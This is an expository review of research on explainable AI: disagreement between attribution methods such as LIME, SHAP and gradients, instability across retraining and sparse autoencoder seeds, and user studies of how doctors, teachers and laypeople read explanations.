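Rank agreement is a harsh score for long lists, so a low value can overstate how much two methods disagree. Suppose two lists of 11 words are the same except that the second has a new word at the top, which pushes the others down one place and the last one off the list. The lists share ten words, yet their rank agreement is zero. Other scores showed that the news explanations were clearly related. The plain gradient and Gradient × Input shared 61% of their top words, compared with about 25% for random lists. Rank correlations were around 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods, and around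 0.2 to 0.4 between Kernel SHAP and the other methods.

The published version adds weighted rank agreement, which gives partial credit to shared features whose ranks differ. Each shared feature contributes 1 − (change in rank)/k. For the top three features in explanations A and B, debt contributes 1 and late payments contribute 2/3, so the score is (1 + 2/3)/3, or about 0.56, compared with 0.33 for plain rank agreement. The COMPAS explanations also scored higher on this measure than on plain rank agreement.

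For the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP used the object outlines as superpixels, and the gradient methods gave every pixel its own attribution. The results were at opposite extremes:

| Methods compared | Features | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and Kernel SHAP | Superpixels | 0.898 |
| Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Pixels | 0.001 |

LIME and Kernel SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85. A correlation of 0.001 is what one would expect from two unrelated rankings.

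Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely the image is divided. This is plausible, but the comparison changes the methods as well as the features. LIME and Kernel SHAP both remove the same regions and fit a linear model to the results, whereas Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad estimate different quantities. A photograph with only a few outlined objects also has few superpixels to rank, which probably makes agreement easier. A fairer test would sum the pixel attributions within each superpixel and compare the two gradient methods again.

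### Choosing between conflicting explanations

In the last part of the study, 13 people from academia and 12 from industry each saw five pairs of explanations. Each pair showed how two methods explained the COMPAS network's prediction for one defendant, whom the network had correctly rated as high risk. The participants said how much the explanations agreed. If they saw any disagreement, they chose one explanation to rely on or answered "it depends".

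The participants judged that the explanations completely agreed in 4% of cases, mostly agreed in 28%, mostly disagreed in 50% and completely disagreed in 18%. How representative these figures are depends on how the researchers chose the defendants, and they give two conflicting accounts. In the main text, they write that they wanted to show various levels of agreement. In an appendix, they write that for each pair of methods they chose the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation. If the appendix is right, the participants saw disagreement in most cases even though the researchers had chosen the explanations that were most highly correlated.

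Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in 7.0%. They answered "it depends" 38% of the time. Industry participants preferred Kernel SHAP more than academics did (about 80% versus 60%).

The most common reasons for choosing a method, at 33%, were its theory, its stability or how recently its paper appeared. In 32% of cases the explanation fitted the participant's intuition better, and in 23% the participant considered LIME or SHAP more suitable for tabular data. The leading reason differed between the four most popular methods:

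| Method chosen | Most common reason | Share of reasons for that method |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Better for tabular data | 36% |
| SmoothGrad | Something in the explanation shown | 58% |
| LIME | Better for tabular data | 54% |
| Integrated Gradients | Its paper is better | 86% |

Participants could have given all of these reasons, except the one for SmoothGrad, without looking at the explanations. A method's theory can be a good reason to choose it, but only if the theory matches what the user wants to know. Being newer or more common is not evidence that a method describes this model correctly.

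Intuition at least depends on the explanation, but it can lead a practitioner to reject an accurate explanation because it looks strange. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. Someone who relied on whichever explanation looked sensible could discard that warning. The explanation of the atheism classifier looked strange because the classifier had learned to recognise atheism from the word "Posting".

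Among the participants who answered "it depends", some distrusted both explanations or did not know which to trust, and others would have combined them or asked a domain expert. One said the choice depends on whether the user wants to compare the person with some baseline individual or to understand the model's immediate local behaviour. This is close to what the theory supports, because the two aims call for different methods.

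Krishna and colleagues also asked about everyday work. Of the 19 participants who had used explanation methods and answered the question, 14 said they encounter disagreements. Three of the other five said they had not really paid attention to the issue. The 14 described how they resolve disagreements:

- Seven (50%) follow personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm or one with good documentation.
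- Five (36%) had no way to resolve them.
- Two (14%) would use another measure, such as a faithfulness score.

The often-quoted finding that 86% of practitioners have no principled way to decide therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people, not to 12 of 25 or to practitioners in general. The abstract of the published version claims only that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics", which the data support. Even the two who would measure faithfulness would have to choose the test carefully, because Han and colleagues found that a test favours explainers that alter the input in the same way as the test does.

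The study measures preferences and does not show how often those preferences led to a wrong explanation. Participants saw fixed charts and could not query the network, as practitioners usually can. Still, if people who know these methods choose by habit, a bank cannot assume that its data science team has resolved the conflict before it sends a letter.

### Heatmaps of chest X-rays

Disagreement between methods can also affect conclusions about which model to use. Elangovan and Ting trained three image networks, DenseNet201, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2, to sort chest X-rays into normal lungs, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They wanted to know which network's heatmaps stayed most stable as training continued, and whether that depended on the heatmap method.

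All three networks had already been trained on ordinary photographs. Elangovan and Ting trained only the final layer for the first ten passes through the X-rays (epochs), then all the layers for the next ten. They compared each image's heatmap at epoch 8 with the one at epoch 19, by which point every network had an AUC above 99%. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random image from a class above a random image from outside it.

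They made the heatmaps with two variants of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map one weight, as Grad-CAM does, but calculates it with higher-order derivatives. LayerCAM gives every position in a feature map its own weight, which preserves more local detail.

Their main measure was intersection over union (IoU). They rescaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and marked the region above 0.2. IoU is the area the two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If the earlier region has 60 cells, the later one has 50 and they share 40, the IoU is 40/70, or about 0.57.

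Elangovan and Ting kept only the 2,430 test images (of 3,354) that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs, so that a heatmap could not move simply because the network had corrected a mistake. The table also gives the pattern correlation, which compares the full heatmaps instead of the marked regions.

| Network | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Pattern correlation, LayerCAM | Pattern correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
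|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Measured by IoU, the most stable network is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of model and method.

The reversal depends on tuberculosis, the only class responsible for InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM. The averages give rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis counts for 53% of each score although it makes up only 4% of the test images. In a separate comparison that appears to count every image equally, the lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting class as a negligible effect. Within individual classes, the ranking of the two networks changes between methods only for pneumonia. Under both methods, InceptionV3 is ahead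 for tuberculosis and lung opacity, and DenseNet201 is ahead for normal lungs and COVID-19.

For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's IoU falls from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201's barely changes, from 0.825 to 0.818. An engineer who checked InceptionV3 only with LayerCAM would miss the drop with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that DenseNet201's dense connections between layers make it less sensitive to the choice of method.

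The ranking of models also depends on how stability is measured. ResNet50V2 ranks first under both methods by pattern correlation but last under both by IoU. IoU can be high simply because the marked regions are large. If two unrelated heatmaps each marked 80% of an image, they would share 64% of it and together cover 96%, for an IoU of 0.67. Readers therefore need to know how large the marked regions are before treating an IoU of 0.7 as a sign of stability.

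Here, too, a stable heatmap was not necessarily the right result, because the networks themselves changed between the two epochs, even though the filter kept the predicted class constant. InceptionV3's performance changed most. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.77 to about 0.96. If it had learned to recognise pneumonia in a new way, a faithful heatmap should have changed.

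The experiment also covers only one task, three networks of a similar type, and two closely related methods. It shows that even methods in the Grad-CAM family can give different impressions of how stable a network is, but it doesn't show how LIME or SHAP would have ranked the same networks.

### Whether the methods ought to agree

There is no obvious reason why methods that answer different questions should agree, and some researchers think this resolves much of the problem of conflicting explanations. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one prefers.

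Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, provide evidence for this reply. They repeated the COMPAS comparison and also found conflicting rankings. But when they compared attributions across defendants one feature at a time, most methods correlated highly, except those based on plain gradients.

Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of a person's features even when each feature's attributions correlate perfectly across people. Suppose a model adds two features, x₁, which averages 0, and x₂, which averages 2. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, a baseline of zeros gives attributions of 1 and 2, so x₂ ranks first. A baseline of average values gives 1 and 0, so x₁ ranks first. The change lowers the attribution for x₂ by 2 for every person, so the two sets of attributions for x₂ correlate perfectly.

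Koenen and Wright then trained networks on artificial data in which they knew each feature's true effect. When they standardised the inputs so that every continuous feature averaged zero, a zero baseline and an average baseline were the same. Most methods then largely agreed, although those that rely on a fixed zero baseline did worse when effects were nonlinear. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad failed to track how much a feature contributed to individual predictions. In a different test, however, the same two methods almost perfectly picked out the ten relevant features from a set of 20 when the effects were linear.

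Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods, and they describe their results as contradicting the disagreement problem. The first conclusion is convincing for their data, but the data contained no interactions or correlated features, which also cause methods to disagree. The second claim is too strong for the refused applicant's case. Her letter ranks the reasons for a single prediction, and changing the baseline can alter that ranking even if the attributions correlate perfectly across all applicants. Koenen and Wright also consider such rankings unsuitable for deciding whether one feature is more important than another.

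The reply explains very well why the gradient methods split into two groups on the tabular data. It also fits the high agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP on photographs, since both measured the effect of removing the same regions. It probably explains only part of the near-zero correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives a dark pixel almost no attribution, even if the gradient is steep. SmoothGrad does not do this, so some disagreement is unsurprising. It is unclear whether this difference alone could remove all correlation, and noise in the gradients of individual pixels may contribute.

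For the X-rays, the reply explains why LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ can give the same network different stability scores. Elangovan and Ting accept this and argue that it strengthens their case, because if the methods measure different things, a researcher who has used only one cannot claim that a network's explanations are stable in general. They are right about that, even though their own reversal is weak.

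Even if the right method depends on the question, that doesn't justify how most participants chose between explanations. They would have had to settle the question first, and almost none of the reasons they gave mentioned one. Disagreement can also indicate an error, because when two methods estimate the same quantity and still differ after enough sampling, at least one of them is wrong.

*Why do explanations fail?* (2024), a typology of explanation failures, points out that faithful explanations that differ may even be useful as a source of diversity when the people involved cooperate. A data scientist who sees that late payments have the steepest gradient and income the largest Shapley value has learned two things about the model. But if the refused applicant's letter lists income first, she cannot tell whether that means her income is far below a typical customer's or that a small raise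 would help her most.

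## Experiments that retrain the model or the explainer

The reasons given to the refused applicant can also change when the bank retrains its model. Suppose the bank records both income and rent, and rent is exactly proportional to income among its past customers. One training run might produce a model that uses only income, and another a model that uses only rent. Both models give her an estimate of 0.20. A marginal SHAP explainer attributes −0.20 to income and nothing to rent for the income model, and the reverse for the rent model. Both explanations are faithful. A good explainer should report this change in the model because it matters to her, since moving to a more expensive flat on the same income would raise her estimate only under the rent model.

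If the bank retrains only the explainer, any change in the explanation comes from the explainer. LIME and SHAP need only a small fit for each prediction, but some tools for looking inside language models are themselves neural networks that must be trained. An unstable explanation can mean different things depending on what the researchers retrained, so Hwang and colleagues used separate seeds for the model and the explainer.

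### Training the same network again

In an early experiment on retrained classifiers, *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) trained some networks to recognise handwritten digits and others to detect oedema, a build-up of fluid, in chest X-rays. They then repeated the training with the same architecture and data, changing only the seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training).

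To compare two trained models, they computed explanations of the same images from both and trained a logistic regression to guess which model each explanation came from. If it is right half the time, it is only guessing. If it is always right, the models' explanations are completely distinguishable. With M as the share of correct guesses, the consistency score is

C = 1 − 2|M − 0.5|,

averaged over pairs of models. It runs from 0 for completely distinguishable explanations to 1 for indistinguishable ones.

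| Model | Images | Explainer | Accuracy on the task | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | SHAP | 94% | 0.94 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | SHAP | 99% | 0.22 |
| Convolutional network | Digits | SHAP | 99% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | SHAP | 99% | 0 |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | SHAP | 76% | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNet-121s | X-rays | SHAP | 81% | 0.34 |
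| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 76% | 0.17 |

A score of 0.33 means that the logistic regression identified the right X-ray network about 83% of the time. Combining several networks into an ensemble barely helped on the X-rays. The support vector machine, an older type of classifier, did far better because its training problem has a single best solution, which the seed and the order of the images hardly affect. Because SHAP also explained the support vector machine, noise in SHAP cannot easily account for the near-zero scores of the digit networks.

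Watson and colleagues conclude that the networks themselves had changed, partly because two standard measures of explanation quality correlated only weakly with consistency (0.4 and −0.3). This is weak evidence, because a low correlation doesn't show that the explanations were faithful. Their comparison of the digit networks' internal activity is more convincing because it doesn't use an explainer. The final layers of two retrained networks were very similar, which fits their similar accuracy, but the middle layers differed considerably.

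It is hard to tell from the score how different the explanations would look to a reader. If a retrained network gave one background pixel a slightly higher attribution in every image, the logistic regression could learn to detect it, and consistency would fall to 0 even though every important pixel kept its rank. Conversely, suppose one loan model ranks debt first for half of the applicants and income first for the rest, and a second model does the reverse. The two collections of explanations would look alike, so consistency would be 1 even though every applicant's leading reason had changed.

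### Many equally accurate networks

Comparing explanations of the same input directly avoids this problem. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with many more models in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. The Rashomon effect means that many models can solve a task equally well in different ways. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on the AG News sentences. Networks for the same dataset saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best, which left 99 for classifying dry beans, 100 for breast cancer, 51 for radar signals and all 20 for news.

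The remaining networks gave almost the same outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between two networks' predicted probabilities ranged from 0.002 to 0.03. Müller and colleagues compared explanations only where both networks chose the same class. They generated the explanations with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Kernel SHAP and LIME.

The top features and their signs differed widely between networks in nearly all cases. Straight-line distances between explanations often did not match this pattern. They were small for gradient methods on the simpler tabular data, much as in the repeated SHAP runs of Hwang and colleagues. For Kernel SHAP on the news data, some of the difference between networks was probably sampling noise. Even with 300 samples, its repeated explanations of a single news network were 0.95 apart on average, compared with 0.01 for LIME,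 although the two methods' values are on different scales.

Equally accurate networks also needed different explainer hyperparameters. By Müller and colleagues' criterion, SmoothGrad had stabilised at 50 noisy copies for 28 of the 100 breast cancer networks, but nine needed 125. A setting tuned on one model may therefore not be enough after retraining. The default sample sizes in Captum, a popular software library, were too small for many of the networks.

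The pairs of methods that disagreed most also varied between networks. For each network, Müller and colleagues ranked the ten possible pairs of methods by how much their top features differed. These rankings had an average correlation of about 0.65 between networks, which probably overstates their similarity because the average excluded correlations that were not statistically significant.

They warn that a model update can confuse users even if accuracy stays the same, because the explanations are likely to change drastically. A bank that updates its model every quarter could give an applicant new reasons even though her circumstances haven't changed. Reusing her old explanation would not solve this, because it describes a model that no longer makes the decision.

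### Different types of model, same decision

Banks may also compare different types of model before choosing one. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five types of model on 24 datasets. Four were based on decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forests) and one was linear (logistic regression). The study compared SHAP explanations between pairs of models, using only the test cases where all five models predicted the same class (about 68%). This produced 93,510 comparisons.

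In 35.4% of them, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8%, and all three differed in 8.0%. Two tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.676, against 0.415 for a tree-based model and logistic regression. A further comparison added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
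| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Neural and linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana attributes the pattern to what each type of model can represent. A linear model gives each feature a fixed weight, so its SHAP value for education cannot depend on a person's work experience. A tree can learn that education matters more when experience is high, and its SHAP values will reflect that. If the data contain such interactions, more training data will not make the two models compute the same function.

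This is a good explanation of some of the disagreement, but the study does not establish that model type is the main cause. Neural networks disagreed with one another nearly as often as linear models disagreed with trees, as Thackshanaramana acknowledges. Three features of the design also make the effect of model type look cleaner than it is:

- The models agreed on the class, which does not mean that they agreed on the estimate. If one model gives an applicant 0.20 and another gives her 0.45, both refuse her, but their attributions have different totals to explain.
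- The explainer changed along with the model. Trees got an exact algorithm called TreeSHAP, and logistic regression got Kernel SHAP with 1,000 samples. When LIME explained both types on five of the datasets, the gap in correlation between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs was 0.078 instead of 0.261. Thackshanaramana puts this down to LIME's use of linear approximations, but the change of SHAP algorithm may have contributed to the larger gap.
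- In a test meant to rule out the effects of retraining, two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 on every dataset. XGBoost's default settings use all the rows and features for every tree, so the new seed probably produced the same model again.

The practical consequences are still considerable. In a dataset of personal incomes, XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction for 200 people, but for 99.5% of them the two models differed in at least one of the top three features. Marital status, relationship and occupation consistently ranked highest for XGBoost, while education, sex and age tended to rank highest for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would have a reason to investigate the logistic regression model but might see no reason to investigate the XGBoost model. In the COMPAS data, for defendants whom both models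 rated as high risk, the top feature was prior convictions for one model and age for the other.

A bank could average the explanations from several models to get a steadier list of reasons, but the average might not describe any of the models. In the rent example, it would give −0.10 to income and −0.10 to rent, although each model uses only one of the two. The disagreement is still useful to the bank because it shows that the reasons given to the applicant depend on which model the bank chooses, even though either model would have refused her.

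### Features inside language models

Researchers who study language models often want to explain what happens inside the model rather than which inputs mattered. One tool they use is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then try to name each feature by examining the text that activates it. These features are patterns the autoencoder learns, unlike income or debt, which somebody chose to record.

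At each token, meaning a word or part of a word, the language model's activity at one layer is a list of numbers h. The autoencoder converts it into feature strengths z and then tries to rebuild h from them:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make ĥ close to h. The function σ keeps most strengths at zero. In the ReLU version, it sets negative values to zero, while a penalty discourages large totals. In the TopK version, it keeps only the k largest values. Each column of W₂ is a direction representing one feature. Researchers compare features from two autoencoders by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

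Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model, the data and the order of the data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's seed. Because features have no natural order, they used an algorithm that pairs the two sets one to one and maximizes their total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if the encoding weights W₁ and the decoding weights W₂ both gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, two autoencoders with 32,768 features shared 42% of them. For the larger Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared 30%.

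Training more autoencoders did not recover all the missing features. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. This is a problem for researchers who hope to list everything a model represents and then check, for example, that it will never lie. Even if they find no feature for deception in one autoencoder, another seed might have produced one.

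A feature can have an accurate description and still not recur in another autoencoder. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for identifying text that activated the feature, but the closest match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. On average, though, features that recurred across more seeds had better descriptions.

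### The number of features

The size of an autoencoder is a hyperparameter, and changing it also changes the features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. One of these detected the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder had been missing information, since adding such features to it generally improved its reconstruction.

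Larger autoencoders also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards fewer active features, so it favours the nine combinations even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

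To look for combinations in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Overall, it captured only 55% of the variation in the original directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size is right for every purpose and recommend trying several.

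Autoencoders can give consistent results across seeds that are still misleading. In the colour example, if every seed produced a "blue square" feature, a reader could wrongly infer that the model has no separate representation of blue.

### How consistent autoencoders can become

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should make consistency a priority. Otherwise, they say, other teams cannot reproduce a finding about a feature, and researchers have to name thousands of features again after each training run. They reject the view that inconsistency is unavoidable, because a TopK autoencoder for Pythia 160M reached a consistency of 0.80.

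That figure is the average similarity between paired features, not the share of features that recurred. An average of 0.80 could arise if three-quarters of the pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity of 0.2. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 reflects what careful tuning can achieve and is little guide to the consistency of a typical autoencoder. Similarity depended strongly on how often a feature was active, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common.

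Learned features can be accurate even when they are inconsistent across training runs. In a test with artificial data, Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 features to represent 80 true ones. The learned features matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but those from different runs matched each other at only 0.77. Because the autoencoder had more features than it needed, each run could learn a different set of good matches.

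The largest follow-up is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different random start. On average, a feature from one run had a 75% chance of reappearing in another. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%.

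| Study | Language model | Features | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Share of features in both of two runs | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Share of features in both of two runs | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 16,384 | Average similarity of paired features | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average chance of reappearing in another run | 75% |

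The results differ partly because the measures and the number of features differ. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added features or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. But even after Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the features were still unstable.

Removing unstable features, even four times as many, damaged the language model's predictions much less than removing stable ones did. The unstable features were also active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. This is reassuring for most purposes, but a measure based on average performance could miss a feature that matters only in rare, dangerous situations.

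Many of the unstable features changed direction between runs, but together they covered much the same region of the model's activity. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. A claim about the region as a whole may therefore hold after retraining, even if the name given to a single feature no longer applies.

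The choice of autoencoder affects stability too:

| Version | Active features per token | Variation captured | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU was the most stable but captured less of the model's activity. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, captured as much as the larger TopK version with about a third as many unstable features. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more stable than TopK, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK the most consistent. This may be because the ReLU autoencoders in Song and colleagues' study had many rarely active features, which lowered their average consistency.

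Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well, but few features recurred across seeds. Comparing seeds can therefore expose a problem that naming features does not, though the "blue square" example shows why passing this check would not be enough.

### Several explanations of one network

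Some researchers go beyond individual features and look for circuits, the parts of a network that work together to produce an output. Two circuit explanations can conflict even without retraining. For example, suppose a small network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One explanation is that it checks whether at least one input is 1 and rules out the case where both are. Another is that it checks for the first input without the second, or the second without the first. Both explanations give the right output for all four input combinations, so testing outputs cannot show which one describes the network.

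Song and colleagues acknowledge research showing that incompatible explanations of this kind can coexist for the same model behaviour. They reply that autoencoders can still reach high consistency, and that a set of features is more useful when it is stable. They also respond to the objection that work on stable features distracts from the study of circuits, arguing that circuits built on shifting features are hard to trust. However, explanations of the two-input network conflict even though it has no such instability.

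Experiments on the network's internal parts can narrow the choice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends switching a feature off to see whether its concept disappears from the model's responses, and activating it alone to see whether the behaviour appears. A feature can fail the first test merely because the model has a backup for it. The survey also recommends reporting stability across seeds and presenting an autoencoder's features as one valid approximate way to divide up the model's activity, since other sets of features may reconstruct that activity equally well.

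## Studies of how experts and laypeople use explanations

A bank or hospital usually shows someone an explanation to help her act on a prediction, for example by catching an error or deciding whether to contest a refusal. To do this, she has to notice if the prediction is wrong, if the explanation contains false statements about the case, or if it misdescribes how the model reached its prediction. Suppose a doctor reads that a model predicted pneumonia because of a cloudy patch in the left lung. If she finds the patch on the X-ray, the explanation is plausible, but she still doesn't know whether the patient has pneumonia or whether the model used the patch.

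Most of the experiments below test whether people catch wrong predictions, because researchers know in advance which ones are wrong. These experiments provide much less evidence on whether people can recognise an explanation that is unfaithful to the model.

### University teachers and student predictions

Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, studied models that predict students' performance in online courses from records of their clicks, such as how many videos they watched and how active they were in the forum. Swamy compared five explainers on the same students and models and found that they systematically disagreed. A teacher might therefore advise a struggling student to study more regularly or to watch more videos, depending on which explainer the university used.

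Swamy then interviewed 26 experienced university professors, who examined explanations from LIME, SHAP and a method based on confounders, which are factors that influence both a student's behaviour and results. The professors thought the explanations were very useful for deciding what to do, but they disagreed about which ones to trust.

This does not show that any of the professors was mistaken. Explainers with different targets can all be right, and knowing how students learn does not tell a professor what a network computed. But a university cannot settle a conflict between explainers by asking an expert, because the answer would depend on which expert it asked.

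Swamy responded by moving from post hoc explainers to models that are interpretable by design. In a later study, 56 teachers compared explanations from four such models for the same four students. Each explanation was a short text with a graph, and the teachers rated it from 1 to 5 on usefulness, trustworthiness, actionability, completeness and conciseness. The highest overall score was 3.78, for a version of Swamy's own model, InterpretCC, that selects a few features for each student and predicts from those alone. The other three models scored between 3.20 and 3.41.

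Teachers who read InterpretCC's explanations could be sure that the model had used the listed features, which LIME and SHAP do not guarantee. But the ratings measure what teachers liked. For trustworthiness, teachers said whether an explanation let them judge if they should trust the model, and nobody checked whether they could tell right predictions from wrong ones. Presentation may also have affected the scores, as Swamy acknowledges, because the explanations of the two competing models needed heavy editing before a non-technical audience could follow them.

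### Doctors reading chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) measured whether explanations helped domain experts catch an AI's mistakes. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained in reading chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. Each participant examined 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

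For one set of 20 images, participants saw the suggestion without an explanation. For the other three sets of 20, they also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both. Kayser and colleagues told participants that a different AI made the suggestions for each set, although the same classifier made them all. To motivate participants, the researchers doubled the pay of the most accurate 20%.

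| Explanation | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 39.6 |
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Text and heatmap | 2.05 | 43.1 |

Participants liked the written explanations best and preferred no explanation to heatmaps. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations.

Accuracy across all the images did not differ significantly between the four formats, but text alone lowered it in some cases and raised it in others. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with text alone than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points lower than with both together. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, their accuracy was about 6 points higher with text alone than with heatmaps or with both. In both situations, text alone made participants more likely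 to go along with the AI.

Three radiologists rated how much clinically correct information each explanation contained. Kayser and colleagues point out that this property differs from faithfulness. Explanations helped when their quality matched the AI's accuracy, so that right suggestions came with good explanations and wrong suggestions with poor ones. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with both text and a heatmap than with no explanation, and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone.

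Explanations tended to do harm when their quality did not match the AI's accuracy. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and explanations that the radiologists had rated highly misled participants into agreeing. In general, when the AI was wrong and the explanation was comparatively good, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI with a written explanation than without one.

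The participants seem to have used the clinical quality of the explanations as a clue to whether the AI was right. This was reasonable, because wrong suggestions usually came with much less accurate explanations. It probably worked less well for text explanations, because the model learned to write from real radiology reports and received the predicted finding as an input. The model could therefore produce a professional-sounding case for that finding whether or not the patient had it.

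Doctors who judge explanations by their clinical quality could also reject a faithful one because it looks strange, although the experiment did not test this. If a network had learned to recognise pneumonia partly from a marker in the corner of one hospital's X-rays, a doctor would probably prefer a heatmap that highlighted the lungs to a faithful one that highlighted the corner.

The AI made a suggestion for every image, so the experiment does not show how well participants would have done on their own. Earlier research on other visual explanations is also mixed. According to Kayser and colleagues, one study found that such explanations improved the diagnoses of doctors who were not specialists in the task, and another found no improvement in the detection of lung nodules.

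### How closely laypeople read

Many laypeople in an online experiment barely read the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants read a table of grades, family background and finances and made a first prediction. They then saw the AI's suggestion, which was right for 11 of the 15 students, and made a final prediction. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw how much each feature mattered, shown as coloured highlighting in the table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

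In the second round of the study, one of the explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the option that contradicted both the data and the AI. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed this instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion. Final decisions made in under two seconds were more accurate (75.1%) than those that took over 20 seconds (66.8%), perhaps because people decide easy cases quickly. These results did not support Spillner and colleagues' initial suspicion that almost nobody had taken the task seriously.

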